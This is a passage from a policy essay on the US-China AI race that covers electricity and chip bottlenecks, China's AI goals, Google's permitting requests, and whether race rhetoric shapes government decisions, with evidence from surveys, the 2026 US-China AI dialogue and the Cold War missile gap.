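American developers have the opposite problem, since they can buy chips faster than utilities can connect them. Majkut (2025), in *An Energy Strategy for National Renewal*, calls electricity "the primary bottleneck constraining AI growth". He and his colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expect American data centers for generative AI to grow from 4 GW in 2024 to 50–84 GW in 2030. Miller agrees that the country can't fully use its advantage in chips because companies struggle to find power.

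A rough calculation supports them. The Institute for Progress expects the United States to produce the equivalent of 6.9 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts at peak and the rest of the data center doubles that, as Epoch AI's method implies for the largest operators, running all of them would take about 19 gigawatts. At past completion rates, projects in the American connection queue would add an average of only about 10 gigawatts of supply a year through 2030. Some of the chips will go abroad or replace older ones, but the gap is large.

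Epoch AI argues that developers can work around the shortage with on-site gas, solar panels, batteries and flexible demand. The best evidence for this view is that electricity makes up a small share of a site's costs. Tripling the price of power would raise Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost of a 1 GW site by only 14%.

US electricity demand averaged about 460 GW in 2023, judging by Gallucci's figures, and peaked at 745 GW in 2024. The grid therefore has a lot of unused capacity for most of the year, which data centers could use if they can cut back at the peak. Congested local lines could still limit how much they can use.

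The other workarounds have limits of their own:

- **Gas:** A large turbine produces about 500 MW, so a 1 GW site needs at least two, plus spares. Majkut reports that prices have doubled and that manufacturers have no free slots until 2028 or 2029.
- **Solar and batteries:** At the average American output, a 1 GW site would need 4.3 GW of panels, six times the size of the country's largest solar project, and enough batteries for the night. Many of the panels and batteries on the American grid come from China, which the White House calls a threat to national security.
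- **Transformers:** Even a site that generates its own power needs them, so it can't escape the wait of three to four years that Google reported.
- **Memory:** American chip designers also depend on suppliers in South Korea and Taiwan. If memory runs short, extra electricity won't produce any more compute.

Local politics can stop a project whatever its source of power. Huang's *The China Shock in the AI Era* reports that voters in ten states considered forty local measures to restrict data centers in the November 2026 elections, and that thirty of them won more than 70% of the vote. Google's requests deal mainly with federal and state approvals, so they would do little about a town that doesn't want a data center.

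The two sides are closer than they sound. Majkut thinks developers care little about the price of power, but the steps he describes them taking, restarting old nuclear plants and building gas turbines at high prices, are workarounds too. The two sides disagree mostly about how far such measures can go before equipment runs out. The largest data centers have kept up with the trend in computing so far, but the harder test will come around 2028, when planned sites fall behind it.

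### What China wants from AI

Whether China's electricity matters also depends on what China wants to do with AI. A country that wants the most capable model needs a huge number of advanced chips in a few places, while one that wants AI in every factory and hospital can spread less powerful chips more widely.

Most of the evidence on government policy suggests that China is focused on using AI widely. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) finds that Chinese leaders want AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and that they talk less about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) than people in Washington do. Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion in value to other industries, such as health care and manufacturing. A panel discussion in Kuo's *The China Debate We're Not Having* (2026) contrasted a sprint to AGI with what the political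 scientist Jeff Ding calls a "diffusion marathon". Graylin doubts that a sprint would have a finish line, and points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

Some evidence points the other way. Some Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI, and a government can change its priorities quickly. RAND describes a National Integrated Computing Network, which would pool computing power across public and private data centers. The AI Futures Project imagined China going further, with a single national project using 10% of the world's compute. Even then it expected a modest American lead, because the top American company would have 15 to 20%. Transformer found no serious effort of this kind, and RAND found that the Chinese state allocates AI chips wastefully.

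Cheap power would help China more in a contest over widespread use, but perhaps not by much. Some Chinese data centers pay half the American rate for electricity, but in Epoch AI's model a discount of that size makes compute only about 3.5% cheaper. RAND expects China to stay at least a close second in AI, but attributes this to private competition, talent and state money. A country can also benefit greatly from AI without having the best model, which is one reason Miller counts use across the economy as part of leadership.

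### How much Google's requests could shift the balance

Google's requests would mainly let American companies use more of the chips they can already buy, widening the United States' existing lead in compute. The CSIS forecasts give a rough upper limit on this effect. If an electricity shortage explained the whole difference between 50 GW and 84 GW in 2030, and Google's requests removed that shortage, American compute would be 68% higher than otherwise. The table compares this increase with changes on the Chinese side, starting from Parrack's estimate and assuming that it counts rented chips as Chinese.

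| Change | American compute as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| The United States reaches 84 GW instead of 50 GW | 15 |
| China loses all its rented compute | 15 |
| China doubles its compute | 4.5 |

Ending the rentals would thus change the ratio as much as the most optimistic buildout, and could do so years earlier. Unlike a buildout, it wouldn't speed up American developers, which matters to anyone worried about safety. In late 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that caps how much compute Chinese companies can rent abroad. Chinese companies may get around it, because a rule that doesn't apply inside the United States could lead them to rent from data centers in Virginia instead.

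The real effect of Google's requests would be smaller than 68%, since money, chips and equipment also limit growth. It would also come slowly, except for flexible data centers and upgrades to existing lines. Google's Caroline Golin said in February 2025 that nuclear power "doesn't play" a part over the next five years, according to NBC News' *Google says U.S. faces a power capacity crisis in AI race*. An interregional line that a developer started planning in 2027 would open between 2034 and 2040 at the usual pace, or between 2030 and 2033 if new laws halved the time.

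China may have more chips to power by the early 2030s than it does now. If Huawei made 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, the top of the estimate that Feith cites, and doubled its output every year, it would match America's 2026 production around 2032. American output will presumably have grown too, and export controls on chipmaking machines could slow Huawei down. But China's spare electricity could start to give it an advantage by then, and the power lines and reactors that Google wants Congress to speed up would be ready at about the same time.

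## Does race language change what governments do?

China's lead in electricity will do little to help it overtake the United States in AI as long as it is short of advanced chips. Politicians can still act on the fear of being overtaken. Critics of race language think this fear changes policy, but officials may also choose a policy for other reasons and mention China because the argument is popular. Looking at what a government decided, its other reasons, and what it did when the race argument conflicted with something it already wanted can help distinguish the two.

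### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". In its opening statement, President Trump calls it a "national security imperative" for the United States to keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *White House releases plan to build US AI infrastructure* (2025), the plan contains more than 90 policy actions, including high-security data centers for the armed forces and national skill standards for electricians.

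Near the start of the infrastructure section, the White House argues that growth in American energy capacity stalled in the 1970s while China quickly expanded its grid, and that America's "path to AI dominance" depends on changing this. It then proposes simpler permitting, a stronger grid and more trained workers, much as Google had. The claim about the 1970s is wrong for power plants, whose total capacity has more than doubled since the mid-1970s. Growth in demand did stall, but only in this century.

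Trump signed his executive order on data-center permits the day he presented the plan, so here the race argument did coincide with a decision. But the faster permits were largely President Biden's policy, and Trump's main change was to drop the conditions attached to them. Dropping them suits a race because conditions slow construction, but it also suits a president who had been cutting environmental rules since his first term. The Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* (2025) reports that the plan told agencies to find and repeal regulations, including environmental laws, that could hinder AI.

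In the same month, Trump signed the budget law that ended tax credits for wind and solar power early. Wind and solar make up most of China's new capacity, so a government worried mainly about China's grid would have had good reason to keep the credits.

### Babin's warning

At the House hearing of February 24, 2026, committee chairman Brian Babin blamed permitting delays, environmental review and regulatory uncertainty for slowing American construction. He warned that without more infrastructure, "we will not simply fall behind China in AI research" but also in economic growth, science and jobs. The text that House Science Committee Republicans published contains no decision. Babin called for research funding, protection of intellectual property, skilled workers and secure supply chains, but endorsed no permitting bill.

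The House had already passed the SPEED Act, its bill to speed up environmental reviews, so the speech can't have caused that vote. Such warnings also didn't settle the dispute over interstate power lines. Members of both parties said they wanted to beat China, but in May Republicans were still resisting more federal power to approve lines, evidently because their view of what states should control mattered more to them than the race.

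### Trump and the brakes

Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development on September 12, 2026. Trump rejected the idea the next day, citing the competition with China. *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some AI regulation but gave no details, and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning of things "that won't happen".

Trump soon added other reasons. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he called the danger "a hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused Amodei of trying to protect an early lead from newer competitors. On September 26 Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared the warnings to those about global warming. In ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects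 combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he says people calling for brakes want to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot".

Someone who thinks the danger of AI is a hoax has no reason to slow down, with or without competition from China, so the race argument may have made little difference to Trump. It could matter more to people who take the danger seriously. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, agreed that AI needed "some guardrails" but did not want America to "lose our edge". Although he accepts the risk, fear of China may be keeping him from passing a law.

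Three days after his refusal, Trump signed a milder measure, the White House accord on AI companies' internal controls. According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on a White House statement, the companies also agreed in December to publish a timetable for technical controls that would stop models from unexpectedly getting into computer systems.

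The table compares what the race argument seems to favor with what the government did on six issues.

| Issue | What the race argument favors | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Permits for data centers | Speed, with few conditions | Kept Biden's faster permits and dropped his conditions |
| Wind and solar tax credits | Keeping them | Ended them early |
| Interstate power lines | Federal approval | Parties still disagreed in May 2026 |
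| Advanced chips for China | Refusing to sell | Let Nvidia sell the H200 |
| Slower AI development | Refusing | Refused |
| Safety talks with China | Staying away | Agreed to them |

Policy clearly matched the race argument on only two of the six issues, permits and the pace of development, and Trump had other reasons for both. Six is a small sample, and someone else might choose different issues. People can also use the race to defend opposite policies. Trump has said that if America does not sell chips to China, the Chinese will make their own, which is an argument for selling in order to win.

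### What experiments have found

A randomized experiment could separate the effect of the language from other influences on a decision. The closest one is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by a research center on AI governance. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Three of the four groups then read a short news article:

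- a National Security Council official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China;
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to common humanity.

Participants then said whether America should invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. The official's article had little effect on either answer. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, and the other messages had little effect.

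This is weak evidence that race language is harmless. The control group had also read that a race was beginning, so the survey tested only the effect of adding to that message. If the groups were about equal, each had about 500 people, and the survey would usually have failed to detect an effect smaller than about a fifth of a standard deviation. The questions concerned military spending and cooperation, and GovAI asked them years before most people had used a chatbot. Uneven dropout doesn't explain the results, though, because GovAI's *Appendix C* shows that about 12 to 14% of each group gave no opinion.

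Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested politicians instead. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Emails containing a story raised engagement by 34%, and those containing expert information raised it by 28%, compared with emails that only described the think tank. Economic and ethical versions did equally well. Their LSE article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), describes the economic version as an argument about competitiveness and reports the same pattern in both parties. Competitiveness is broader than a race with China, though, and a legislator whose office responds to an email may still vote the other way.

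Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money but built up a risk of loss that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fear of falling behind, early habits and the opponent's behavior all helped explain unsafe choices, which attitudes to risk alone did not explain. This supports the idea that warnings about falling behind could matter. But every pair was in the same kind of race, so the experiment did not test the effect of merely describing a situation as a race.

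Polls suggest that Americans want their country to lead in AI and also want AI regulated. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 people rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale of 0 to 10. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. This shows that mentioning China does not automatically turn voters against regulation, but everyone in the poll faced the same forced choice, so it can't show how many would have chosen rules if China had not been mentioned.

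*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country study, found that respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. In the two leading AI countries, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Rivalry between the two countries could explain the difference, but people in a powerful country may also expect it to write its own rules.

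Race language may plausibly weaken support for AI safety rules, but no experiment here tests this directly. None of these studies told a randomly chosen group that AI was a race with China and then compared its support for safety rules with that of a group that wasn't told.

### How Beijing has responded

Chinese leaders usually answer American talk of winning the AI race by calling for cooperation. At their meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two presidents' positions. State media can be harsher, as the Global Times was about Amodei's proposal. Analysts such as Ó hÉigeartaigh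 warn that American race language could eventually persuade Beijing to race, but it is hard to find a Chinese decision that clearly resulted from that language.

American actions offer a simpler explanation than race language for much of what China does. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200 chips because they are trying to build their own supply, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Export controls would give them a reason to do that even if American officials never mentioned a race.

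China has also slowed its own companies while they were behind. The Carnegie Endowment describes rules from 2023 that require developers to register and test public models before release. A model must give "correct" answers to at least 90% of questions on sensitive political and social topics. Some companies initially waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI. Much of this was censorship, so it is weak evidence of whether Beijing would accept delay to prevent a catastrophe, but it shows that a government well behind a rival can still make its developers wait.

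### The dialogue and its state in December

On September 25, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two sides had already held a first session while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. The day after the announcement, Trump said of working with China on AI, "I would rather not integrate."

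Two months later, Trump was describing joint guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he and Xi had agreed to establish them, but does not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. Trump had not given up competing, as he also promised to keep pushing for data centers and to stop American companies from building them abroad. A run of technology outages and voters' hostility to data centers may have influenced his change of tone more than any new view of China.

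In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterward (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither has explained how anyone would check it. By early December, the two countries had a dialogue, a promised incident channel and two spoken understandings. It is unclear whether the dialogue held the separate November session that both governments had promised.

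These agreements are good evidence that rivals can cooperate, since the two governments reached them while competing openly and while Washington was tightening limits on the compute China can rent. They are much weaker evidence that rivals will accept restraint, because nothing agreed so far requires either country to train a model later or build a data center more slowly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes this pattern, in which every major player supports "responsible AI" but puts off concrete limits.

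### The missile gap

The United States has built weapons before because it wrongly feared falling behind. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. The next year, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing this "missile gap". By September 1961, with photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably about four.

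The mistaken belief in a missile gap did put pressure on the government to build missiles. President Eisenhower sped up missile programs after Sputnik, although photographs from secret spy flights made him doubt the gap. Kennedy won the election after promising to do more. In February 1961 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, but Kennedy still asked Congress for more missiles the next month. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines.

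The fear therefore explains only part of the American missile buildup. Kennedy also wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack, and the Air Force had wanted even more missiles than he did. Governments can also keep promises made during a scare after the scare has passed. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, though historians disagree about how much of that was a response to the American buildup.

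AI differs from the missile case. China really is adding electricity faster than the United States, and the likely mistake is to conclude that it will therefore win at AI. Outsiders can compare published models and count data centers from satellite images, so a large error is less likely to last. The government bought the missiles, but private companies pay for data centers and expect customers to use them. Some of those companies would keep building even if nobody in Washington were afraid of China.

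### How much credit or blame belongs to Google

Google didn't invent the race argument, and others used it more often and more forcefully. The White House already assumed a contest when it asked for advice on its Action Plan. More than 10,000 people and organizations sent comments, and OpenAI's relied on arguments about China far more than Google's did. Transformer quotes Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, who says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The AI Now Institute reports that industry groups have used the race to argue against antitrust and privacy rules and for public money.

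Support for the finished plan was also broad. The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, includes a list of statements welcoming it, among them one from Anthropic, which called it a strategy "to maintain America's advantage in AI development". The White House would very probably have published much the same plan if Google had said nothing about leadership or a race.

Google's record in Washington supports the same conclusion. Google got faster permits, which the administration already wanted, but Congress cut short the wind and solar tax credits and did not settle who approves interstate transmission lines. The company may have had more influence over technical details, such as how planners consider new transmission equipment, but that influence comes from expertise in the grid that few other groups have and doesn't depend on race language.

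Nvidia may offer a better example of one company changing policy. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, wanted to sell advanced chips to China, and the administration allowed sales of the H200. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also favored sales, so Nvidia was not solely responsible for the decision. But Nvidia had a specific request that the president could grant without Congress, and that request went against much of the race talk in Washington.
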